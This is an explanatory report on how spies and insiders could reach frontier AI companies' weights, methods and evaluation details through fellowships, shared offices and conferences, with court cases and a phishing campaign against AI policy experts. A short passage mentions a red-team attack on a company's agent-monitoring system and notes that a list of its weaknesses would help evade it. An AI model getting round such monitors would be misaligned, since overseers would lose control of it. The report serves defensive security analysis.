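# Insider and espionage threats to frontier AI through open research communities

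## What AI companies protect and how outside researchers come near it

Frontier AI refers to the most capable AI models at a given time and to the companies that build them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies keep much of their work secret, but they also rely on outside researchers at universities, nonprofits and government institutes to test new models for danger and look for ways to keep them under control. Researchers in this field, called AI safety, share drafts, try out models before release, work in the same shared offices as company staff and change employers often. These practices speed up the research, but they may also give a spy or disloyal employee a way to reach the companies' secrets.

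Most evidence about that danger comes from related cases, mainly thefts by company employees and approaches by state intelligence services to academics and policy experts. There is little evidence about safety researchers themselves.

### Three things worth stealing

A trained model is a large file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A thief can also train it further for their own purposes, and needs no research programme to profit from it, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND. The company's monitoring and account bans run on its own servers, so they don't affect a stolen copy.

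An algorithmic secret, which RAND calls an "algorithmic insight", is an unpublished technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. These secrets range from a couple of sentences to tens of thousands of lines of training code. A thief gets a better way of building models rather than a working model, and can reuse it for each new generation if they have the computers, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen it before publication could have improved every language model they trained from then on. A thief without the computers could still sell the method to someone who had them.

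The same report estimates that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. On those figures, a thief who stole a full year of a leading company's methods could match its results with about a third of the hardware otherwise needed. However, a single conversation would not reveal a year of methods, and many of the gains in that period came from published papers.

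Evaluation details are the test questions, scoring rules, thresholds and unpublished findings that people use to judge whether a model is dangerous. A developer who has the questions can train a model on them and then report a score that means very little. The findings can be more valuable than the questions. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. A private list of weaknesses in such a system would help anyone trying to evade it.

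Outside researchers write many of these tests. Unlike weights and most algorithmic secrets, which are created inside AI companies, evaluation details often start on the laptops of people who have never worked at one.

### The open safety research network

Much of the field grew up outside the universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, modern work on making AI act in accordance with human values goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, some 25 years ago. A few established academics took the subject up in the years that followed, but most dismissed it until quite recently. The best-known university group is probably Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Companies and better-funded nonprofits now do a growing share of the work, Transformer reports, since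 training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. (Transformer covers AI, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the field that the article describes.)

Among the nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research come closest to the companies' products. In June 2026, METR published its pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As of August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's profile *AI evaluation and safety research*. METR takes no money from AI companies but makes considerable use of free model access.

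Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, tests leading models before release. In 2026 it assessed a Chinese model, Kimi K3, with its American counterpart, CAISI. The institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, which brings it near algorithmic secrets as well as finished models. It and its partners also fund 60 outside research projects through its Alignment Project, with £27 million in total. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, and that the British institute cannot compel any company to share a model. It relies on companies' goodwill, which one serious leak could greatly reduce.

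New people mostly enter through fellowships. The largest is MATS, whose summer 2026 programme planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in Berkeley and London, including mentors from Anthropic and the British institute. The companies also run their own fellowships. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company full-time. OpenAI (2026) started a pilot fellowship for outside researchers in September.

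Researchers from different organisations also meet in shared workspaces. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, hosts over 200 people a week from dozens of organisations across nonprofits, academia, industry and government, according to its job advert *Program Coordinator (UX)*. Its staff support the fellows of two rival companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. FAR.Labs, also in Berkeley, has more than 40 members, according to *Co-working Space Manager*, a job advert from its parent nonprofit FAR.AI. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023 and has housed Apollo Research, several training programmes and some independent researchers. One of its social evenings, *Dine & Align*, drew 61 people.

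Much of the online discussion happens on LessWrong, a public forum, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Researchers usually release papers as preprints, before journal review, and also present at large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML.

Researchers in these communities rely largely on acquaintance where people elsewhere use formal checks. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger has to be vetted, while someone he already knows is "just so much easier". Most small fields work this way. A spy who is new to the field will therefore struggle to get a first introduction but will get later ones easily.

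### One project, from application to publication

An invented example makes it easier to see what all this exposes. Mara is a physics graduate who wants to find out whether AI models withhold dangerous knowledge when they detect signs of a test.

She applies to a fellowship that works like MATS, which accepts applicants of any nationality. The first form takes an hour or two, going by MATS's estimate for its own. Work tests, interviews and a questionnaire for her references follow. At this stage, programme staff and mentors see her record and ideas, while she sees only what the mentors have published about their interests.

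Once the programme starts, information also flows from the companies to the participants. In one group of MATS projects, Anthropic holds an opening session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects they want done. Mara picks one, but everyone in the room hears all the pitches. Even if no single pitch contains a secret, a person who took careful notes would leave with a decent picture of which problems company researchers are currently worried about.

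By the sixth week Mara has a draft. She sends a link to her mentor, two other fellows and eight people whose opinion she values. They can all read her test questions, scoring method and first results, as well as one another's comments. Suppose the mentor, who works at a company, notes in the margin that a larger unreleased model shows the same effect. Mara and ten other people now know an unpublished finding about a model the company has not officially acknowledged, and any of them can forward the link.

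Most fellows get little special access to models. Anthropic tells applicants that its fellows will mainly use open models and public interfaces, and OpenAI gives its fellows credits for its models but no access to internal systems. Mara would have more access if a nonprofit evaluator ran her tests with her on a model three weeks before its release. She would learn what the model can do before the company's competitors did, and the company would receive her prompts, so its logs would contain her secret test questions. The weights would stay on the company's servers throughout, but some safety research needs deeper access to the model's internal workings, which increases the exposure.

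Mara then gives a workshop talk. Constellation runs a weekly seminar series and has held a day-long workshop for people from industry, and her audience is similar, with perhaps 60 people, some from rival companies. She shows them results that are not yet public, and most of them have phones that can photograph a slide. Over dinner, somebody asks what she tried that did not work. She answers because it is a good question and because papers rarely report dead ends, even though knowing about them can save another team weeks.

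Finally she publishes a preprint, a forum post, her code and half of her test questions for anyone to read. She holds back the other half so that developers cannot train on it, but she, her mentor, the evaluator and the company all keep copies. If a company employee is a co-author, the company will probably review the paper before it is published. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described that review to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, and said most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. If this one account is typical, reviewers check more carefully for harm to the company's reputation than for leaked secrets.

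Mara has never been near the model weights. That changes if she takes a job at the company, as over a third of Anthropic's past fellows did.

### Insiders and impostors

An insider is an employee, contractor or guest researcher who misuses access that an organisation has granted them. If the unpublished half of Mara's test questions turned up at a rival developer, the leak could have several quite different explanations.

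A malicious insider, such as a co-author who held a grudge or had found a buyer, copied the file on their own initiative. A recruited insider was honest when the project began, but somebody turned them later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include bribery, extortion and seduction among the methods an attacker might use to do this. A careless insider meant no harm, but left a laptop open in a café or talked too freely at the seminar dinner, as the mentor might have. An outsider posing as a colleague never had any access. They wrote to Mara as a fellow researcher with a similar project and asked intelligent questions for a month, and she told them what they wanted to know. Intelligence professionals call this elicitation, which means drawing out sensitive information in seemingly ordinary conversation.

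People can move between these categories over time. An impostor who gets hired becomes an insider, and RAND lists this as "candidate placement". A background check at the start might catch the impostor and perhaps the malicious insider, but it can't prevent leaks from someone who takes a bribe two years later or someone who likes to talk.

Experts consulted for the RAND report consistently rated human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through people, as the most feasible method of attack. The 20 experts in AI research and security, ten of whom took part in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, rated how feasible each method would be for different attackers. They singled out employees who leak by accident in casual conversation or conference talks. The ratings are expert judgements, not based on a count of incidents, and they concern company staff. Because fellows and outside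 evaluators go to the same dinners as staff, applying the ratings to them is a fairly natural inference, but still an inference.

### How much an attacker can spend

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation. The scale comes from an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights, and its figures are rough upper limits.

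| Capacity | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy openings |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies; also any insider |
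| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group, foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public techniques | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation of a leading state |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place insiders in the third row because a company must invest about as much to defend against them as against a criminal syndicate, even though a disgruntled researcher has no team or million dollars and the defences differ in part. The insider in their example is a senior member of the research team, with far more access than Mara had. An insider who works for a foreign service also has that service's resources, so the row for a lone employee understates the problem in that case.

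RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so even a fellowship or a small nonprofit could be a target. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, argues that AI companies face threats from states that no company can handle alone. The paper discloses that some of its authors sell security services to those companies, but the argument still seems hard to dispute. It applies with more force to a nonprofit without a security department.

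Attackers do not always need money, though. The RAND experts judged some methods feasible even for an OC1 amateur, including deceiving staff into giving up access and exploiting former employees.

### What is on record

Theft by company staff is documented. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in a company conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), reported that he faced no espionage charge and that the government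 had not said whether he acted alone. The case is still an accusation, but the alleged use of a microphone suggests an interest in what staff discuss, which can include algorithmic secrets and evaluation findings, rather than in weight files, which a microphone cannot capture.

As of early December 2026, no confirmed case appears to be public of a fellow, outside evaluator or visiting researcher stealing any of the three assets, or of a spy obtaining them through a forum, shared office or workshop. The risk of theft by this route is largely inferred from what members of the safety research network can see and from what has happened elsewhere.

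The absence of known cases has two plausible explanations. Thefts may go undetected, since a conversation leaves no log and a small nonprofit may never notice that it has lost something. Or thieves may prefer to place or recruit somebody inside a company, where all three assets are within reach. The second explanation seems more likely for weights, which hardly any outsider can access. The absence of known cases is much less reassuring for evaluation details, which outsiders write and keep on their own machines.

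## What the documented insider cases show

In the best-known thefts of AI secrets, the accused was an employee with a company badge and laptop. American prosecutors can bring two main charges in such cases. For theft of trade secrets, they must prove that someone took valuable confidential information to benefit a person or company other than its owner. For economic espionage, they must also prove that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes this link to a state as the only difference between the charges. Each count of theft carries up to 10 years in prison, and each count of espionage up to 15. In the AI case with the fullest public record, a jury convicted the defendant on both charges, and a judge later threw out the espionage convictions.

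### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 as a mid-level software engineer and worked on the data centres that train its AI models. According to an account of his trial in The Wire China, a business magazine, part of his job was clustering, or linking thousands of chips to train one model together. The work gave him access to internal documents on Nvidia's chips and on Google's own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit.

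He used ordinary software to take the material. He copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google account. He uploaded 129 files on 21 May 2022, and two more rounds in the following months brought the total to nearly 600. By spring 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to the government's count in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

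The jury found that the secrets concerned the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train and run large models. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a press release on the verdict, lists the design of the chips, the software that lets them communicate and the software that coordinates thousands of them. It lists no model weights. The files count as algorithmic secrets, but they concern computing infrastructure more than the models themselves.

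How much the files were worth to anyone else is unclear. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files or opened them after uploading them. An expert witness for the defence thought it "very implausible" that somebody could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, though he was asking them for money.

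His motive is much clearer, because he left a long trail of messages. A recruiter in China had been in touch with him since 2020 and introduced him to six companies, with little success. One rejected him for lack of experience developing graphics chips. Another worried that engineers used to Google's self-built systems would adapt badly elsewhere. In May 2022 he spoke to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that wanted a chief technology officer. The uploads began the same month. Rongshu offered him the job in June, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and he accepted while keeping his job at Google.

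That August, Yuan sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Google's intranet and asked whether he knew it. Ding said he knew it completely. Yuan then suggested that Ding tell the software team about it at the following Thursday's meeting, and asked whether any of it was confidential. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. He wrote that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was no longer confidential once a person had left the job. Many engineers who would never copy a file probably believe something similar.

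The two men spent early 2023 looking for investors and found none. Ding left Rongshu in April, applied to MiraclePlus, a prestigious Beijing start-up incubator, and founded his own company, Zhisuan. According to prosecutors, he deceived the incubator as well as his employer. The product in his demonstration video was Google's. He listed a referee he had never met, a Google vice president, and gave a contact email address that he controlled himself. When the incubator asked for a call with the referee, Ding downloaded a program that changes the user's voice. It is unclear whether the call took place, but the incubator accepted him.

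#### How Google found out

Google had a chance to stop Ding in early December 2023. Its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to his personal account and suspected he might be planning to poach colleagues. On a video call, an investigator noticed that Ding's room was very dark. Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning. He said he was not looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. In California, Ding's intern was swiping Ding's badge to make it look as though he was in the office, and nobody at Google compared the badge records with the location of his laptop.

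Less than three weeks later, someone outside the company, whose identity is not publicly known, told Google about his presentation at MiraclePlus. Google suspended his access within about an hour and soon found the other uploads. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Judging by what Google's own staff said at the trial, The Next Web gives the company too much credit for detecting the theft. Google logged about three trillion data points on employees' activity each day, and its software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events. A member of the security team testified that Ding's copying and pasting had removed the author names and folder details that the automatic warnings relied on. Nineteen months passed between the first upload and the tip. A former American defence official who tracks Chinese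 economic espionage told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats had been "horrific".

#### The link to the Chinese state

Ding did approach public bodies in China. In November 2023 he reported that a state-owned group in Shanghai was willing to invest 10 million yuan in his start-up if the incubator's founder took part. He met officials from a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing, and his pitch named a state-owned supercomputing company and a ministry think tank as prospective customers. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. (Such programmes are one of several ways in which states recruit researchers.)

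The judge, Vince Chhabria, saw a problem with the timing. Prosecutors had based the theft charges on uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but the contacts with state bodies came that autumn. At a hearing in June 2026, he called it a "real stretch" to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October, Courthouse News reported. In June 2025 he had let the espionage charges go to trial but had already said the claim that Ding wanted to benefit China instead of himself "seems dubious", according to the case summary in Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2024).

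Judge Chhabria upheld the theft counts in June 2026, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to the legal news service MLex. In August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He wrote that by the last months of 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

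The reasoning seems sound under criminal law, but it is not very reassuring for Google. If the start-up had succeeded, state-owned customers might have obtained the technology without any intelligence officer's involvement. A company that wants to keep its methods from a foreign government therefore has to worry about ambitious employees as well as spies.

#### Verdict and sentence

| Date | Event |
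|---|---|
| March 2024 | Prosecutors charge Ding with four counts of theft of trade secrets |
| February 2025 | A new indictment has seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret |
| 29 January 2026 | After an 11-day trial, the jury convicts him on all 14 counts |
| 20 August 2026 | The judge acquits him on the seven espionage counts and leaves the seven theft counts in place |
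| 1 September 2026 | The judge sentences him to one year in prison, minus one day |
| 19 October 2026 | The State Department sanctions Zhisuan and four entities connected to MiraclePlus |

Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) confirms the split result. The sentence also includes two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. MLex's *Former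 Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that he was appealing his conviction when the State Department announced the sanctions on his company.

The sanctions rest on a law about foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. That theft need not involve a government, so the sanctions do not revive the espionage charge. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage two months after the judge had acquitted him of it. Readers who rely on the January press release will make the same mistake.

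### The recorder at OpenAI

The second case is recent and has not gone to trial. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025 and worked on a product team. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder in an executive conference room, which he was not authorised to enter. According to the complaint, as summarised in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments.

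OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026 in a USB port on the back of a television. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The company concluded that it had been there for about two days. It is not publicly known whether the recorder captured anything useful or whether anyone received a recording.

The company then investigated with its own AI models, which it says helped it understand the device and trace it to an employee. The complaint also cites security footage that placed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, as Tucker reported. He had also used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. OpenAI put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him entering and checking behind the television. In another room, staff opened an unattended bag and found his wallet, identification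 and a second, similar recorder. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to plant more recorders.

Several senior officials presented the arrest as a matter of foreign threats, and the Director of National Intelligence issued a statement about it. None of this is evidence that Saudi Arabia directed him. Prosecutors did not explain in the complaint what the recordings were for. In asking the court to keep him in custody, they argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. That is a reason to think he might flee, but it would also apply to many wealthy foreigners with no connection to espionage.

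FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and he first appeared in court four days later. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. The court ordered him to stay in custody, and OpenAI has dismissed him. He has not been convicted.

OpenAI's statement that it had seen no sign of stolen weights or code is useful but limited. The company had an interest in calming its customers, it qualified the statement with "at this time", and the FBI was still investigating. The statement also did not cover information shared in conversation.

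### Other insiders, other buyers

Some companies sue instead of waiting for prosecutors. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had worked on its chatbot, Grok. xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal device before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and that it had found the copying in its own security logs. The alleged beneficiary was an American rival, and xAI did not accuse any foreign state. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and xAI has an interest in making Li look dangerous.

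In the chip industry, an Israeli citizen who worked in Arizona pleaded guilty in 2026 to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data. The sentence was time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. Other recent cases involve moving the hardware itself. Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation, and American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China. Smugglers of finished chips do not need research secrets, so these hardware cases provide little evidence about research networks.

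In an earlier Google case, Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on the company's self-driving cars before becoming an executive at Uber, pleaded guilty in 2020 to one of 33 counts of trade secret theft. The court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. His prison sentence was six months longer than Ding's, though his case involved a move to an American competitor. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

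A case from outside AI shows a clearer route to a foreign government. Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for an American defence contractor, stole eight "zero-day exploits", which are methods of breaking into software through flaws that nobody has yet fixed. The exploits went to a Russian broker that advertises itself as a supplier to the Russian government, among other customers, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). Williams did not have to know any intelligence officers, because the broker dealt with the customers.

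A similar broker could plausibly trade in algorithmic secrets or evaluation findings, although no such business appears to be publicly known. A private list of ways to get around a model's safeguards would probably be the easiest of these to sell, since it resembles an exploit and the buyer would need no data centre to use it.

| Case | Access | Material | Apparent motive | Foreign state's role | Legal position |
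|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Engineer on AI data centres | Chip and supercomputer designs | New job, then own start-up | Sought state-linked partners; judge found espionage unproven | Convicted of theft; appealing |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Product engineer with no right to enter the room | Allegedly, executives' conversations | Unknown | None shown | Charged, in custody |
| Li, xAI | Engineer on Grok | Allegedly, confidential files | Allegedly, job at a rival | None alleged | Civil suit |
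| Levandowski, Google | Engineer on self-driving cars | Self-driving car files | Move to a competitor | None alleged | Guilty plea, prison sentence, pardon |
| Williams, defence contractor | Employee | Eight software exploits | Sale to a broker | Russian government among the broker's customers | US sanctions on the broker |

### Careers and research communities

In three of the five cases in the table, the proven or alleged aim was a better job or a new company. Williams supplied material to a broker, and Alfozan's purpose is unknown. Prosecutors have not proved in any of the three AI cases that the person worked for a foreign intelligence service. The five cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't show how common each motive is, but they are consistent with the judge's view that Ding acted in his own interest.

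The accused in all five cases already had access through their jobs, so they didn't need a research community. As far as the public record shows, no fellowship, forum, shared office or safety workshop played a part. This modestly supports the view that a thief who wants weights or code will do better inside a company than in the research communities around it.

Ding's case still has some lessons for people who run open research communities, because he spent much of 2023 in an incubator. Like a fellowship, an incubator selects promising strangers, introduces them to influential people and relies on references. The incubator, MiraclePlus, contacted his supposed referee at an address Ding had supplied and got a friendly reply. A fellowship that sends a questionnaire to whatever address an applicant enters has the same weakness. Organizers can guard against this by looking up the referee's address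 independently, which takes about five minutes.

Yuan invited Ding to tell the software team about Google's intranet at a meeting. This is even closer to the risk in safety research, because researchers make similar requests of colleagues every week. There is no evidence that Ding gave the talk. If he had given it from memory, Google's upload monitoring would have recorded nothing, and prosecutors would have had a much weaker case than the one they built on 1,255 files.

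The career motive also applies to more people in the safety field than the espionage motive does. Very few fellows will ever hear from a foreign intelligence service, but most will look for a job, often at a competitor of a company they have already worked with. Someone in that position might be tempted to reveal a little too much of what they know. The documented cases can't show how often this happens, since nearly all of them began with copied files or a physical device.

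Public exposure also worked against Ding. He showed a slide on stage in Beijing about having developed Google's computing platform, and the incubator published a summary the next day. An outsider told Google within about a month. People in a small, talkative field often notice when a colleague claims somebody else's work, so such a field may be easier to steal from but also quicker to catch a thief who boasts. This kind of detection would not catch a buyer who keeps quiet.

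### Thefts that never become cases

These cases include only people who were caught, and some were easy to catch. Ding drew attention to himself by advertising, and anybody who looked behind the television could find the OpenAI recorder. A more careful person who memorised a method or photographed a few slides would be far less likely to appear in any court record. Since trained spies are presumably more careful than frustrated engineers, known cases probably understate the share of thefts that spies commit.

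Prosecutors may bias the record in the opposite direction, because they choose which cases to bring and how to describe them. The Justice Department publicized Ding's arrest as widely as it could, and The Wire China describes his case as the kind the department wanted to pursue after several failed prosecutions of academics. Officials looking for a foreign government's involvement will tend to bring cases that seem to have it, and Ding's case shows that a jury can agree with them on thin evidence. Even a case against a state-owned company can fail. In July 2026 the department permanently dropped a 15-year-old espionage prosecution of the Chinese firm Pangang, as the law firm Sidley reports in *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The real proportion of thefts with a state behind them could be higher or lower than the public record suggests, and there's no good way to correct for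 both biases.

Employers also have reasons to keep quiet. In a trade secrets trial, prosecutors have to show that the material was secret, valuable and properly protected. The defence in Ding's case told the jury to hold the government to that burden for each of the 105 documents. Google's security staff had to explain in open court how they had missed him for so long. A company that expects such questions may prefer to dismiss the employee, collect a signed promise and say nothing. Companies can also dismiss people for sharing documents when the sharing would never support a criminal case. How often companies keep quiet is unknown because they don't disclose those cases. OpenAI did go to the FBI, although the complaint did not name the company, which later confirmed its involvement.

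A small organisation could suffer several thefts without noticing any. Google had automatic monitoring, a security department and a helpful informant, and still took 19 months to discover a theft. Suppose a nonprofit with none of these notices one theft in ten. If it suffered five independent thefts, the chance that it noticed none of them would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and a better-run organisation might do much better. But at anything close to that rate, an evaluator that has never discovered a theft has learned little about whether one has happened.

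## How state services approach researchers

The people in the cases above already worked for the companies whose secrets they took or allegedly wanted. A foreign intelligence service usually starts without access and has to find someone who has it. Its officers may pose as colleagues, pay for a report, start a romance or pressure a target's parents. The evidence for these methods ranges from detailed technical findings to hearsay, and nearly all of it concerns officials, company staff and academics outside AI safety.

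### From public profile to paid secret

Canada's intelligence service describes four stages of an online approach in *Safeguarding our secrets*, the Government of Canada's edition of a warning that five allied countries issued together in June 2026. The stages are targeting, approach, testing and recruitment.

People working for a foreign intelligence service first search the internet for someone with useful access. They make contact under cover, often as a recruiter or consultant at a company with a dull, believable name, and soon move the conversation to email or another platform. They then offer money for a report on a harmless subject and may arrange a meeting with "clients" who are intelligence officers. If that goes well, the service pays the target regularly for privileged and sometimes confidential information. Its recruiters may never reveal whom they work for, which lets the target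 deny having known.

Mara, the invented fellow from earlier, would be easy to find because her programme's website gives her name, topic and mentor. A consultancy she has never heard of might offer her $500 to summarise the public debate about testing AI models, which she could do honestly in an afternoon. It might then say its client will pay $2,000 for a second report, on what company researchers are saying in private. Because she has already been paid once and likes her contact, she may not notice that the consultancy is now asking for private information.

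A researcher would not need to know any secrets to be useful to a state service. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, warned that a person's insights and contacts can form valuable "pieces of the jigsaw", according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. In AI safety, these might include who is testing which model, or who has fallen out with their employer. Most researchers would readily tell a friendly colleague either of those things.

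### How well documented each method is

No public case appears to show a state service using any of these methods against someone identified as an AI safety researcher. The table grades each method by the closest case on record.

| Method | Closest targets on record | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a colleague to steal passwords | AI policy experts at think tanks and universities | Seen against other AI experts |
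| Paid consulting and false job adverts | Officials and a congressional staffer; security agencies say academics too | Seen against academics, on the agencies' word |
| Elicitation in conversation | Students researching China, contacted online | Seen against academics online; only thought feasible at AI conferences |
| Romantic approaches | A Google AI engineer, by his own anonymous account | Seen against other AI experts, on thin evidence |
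| Planted job candidates | None in AI | Only thought feasible |
| Pressure on students and their families | Chinese students at American universities | Reported against academics, mostly by anonymous sources |

The top grade is empty, but this is slightly less reassuring than it seems. Many people who work on AI regulation attend the same events as safety researchers, and some do both jobs. Because the people approached are rarely named, a safety researcher could already be among them.

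### TA419 and the invented committee

The best-documented approach to AI experts took place in July 2026. Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company, attributes it to a hacking group that it calls TA419 and considers aligned with China.

From 8 July the group sent emails in the name of Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science and technology office, and then in the name of Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. The emails invited American AI policy experts to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate Foreign Relations Committee report on AI export controls and supply chains, according to *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026).

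These first emails contained no malicious link. They were apparently meant to start a conversation and build trust, as Otto (2026) writes in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*. Anyone who replied received a link that promised more information but led to a fake sign-in page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service. The page relayed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft's real servers, so the login would succeed and the attackers could take over the resulting session. A one-time code on the victim's phone would not have stopped them, because the victim would have entered it on the fake page too.

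The campaign targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations. Reuters identified one of them as Alex Engler, who once worked at the White House and now runs the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, Engler received an invitation from "Parker" to join a new AI policy project. He thought the email felt "slightly, nebulously off", asked others in the field and realised the sender was an impostor. The real Parker knew of two people, including Engler, who had received suspicious messages in her name.

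Engler's reaction is worth copying because it took a few messages and no technical knowledge. It also shows that acquaintance within a field can help expose an impostor as well as help one gain trust. TA419 used a name that people in AI policy trusted, but the field is so small that the targets could easily check with one another.

In February 2026, the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The subject was very controversial at the time, and an analyst who cared about it would have had good reason to answer.

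In *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets, which match the priorities of Chinese intelligence. The group has targeted American and Japanese think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms since at least April 2025. Proofpoint did not directly link the campaign to the Chinese government or say whether anyone had lost an account. China's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, but Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

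Proofpoint told Reuters that the targeting suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". The invitations fit that view, since a thief who wanted algorithmic secrets would have had little reason to write to experts on export controls. However, the stolen mailbox of someone who advises governments on AI testing may well contain unpublished evaluation findings.

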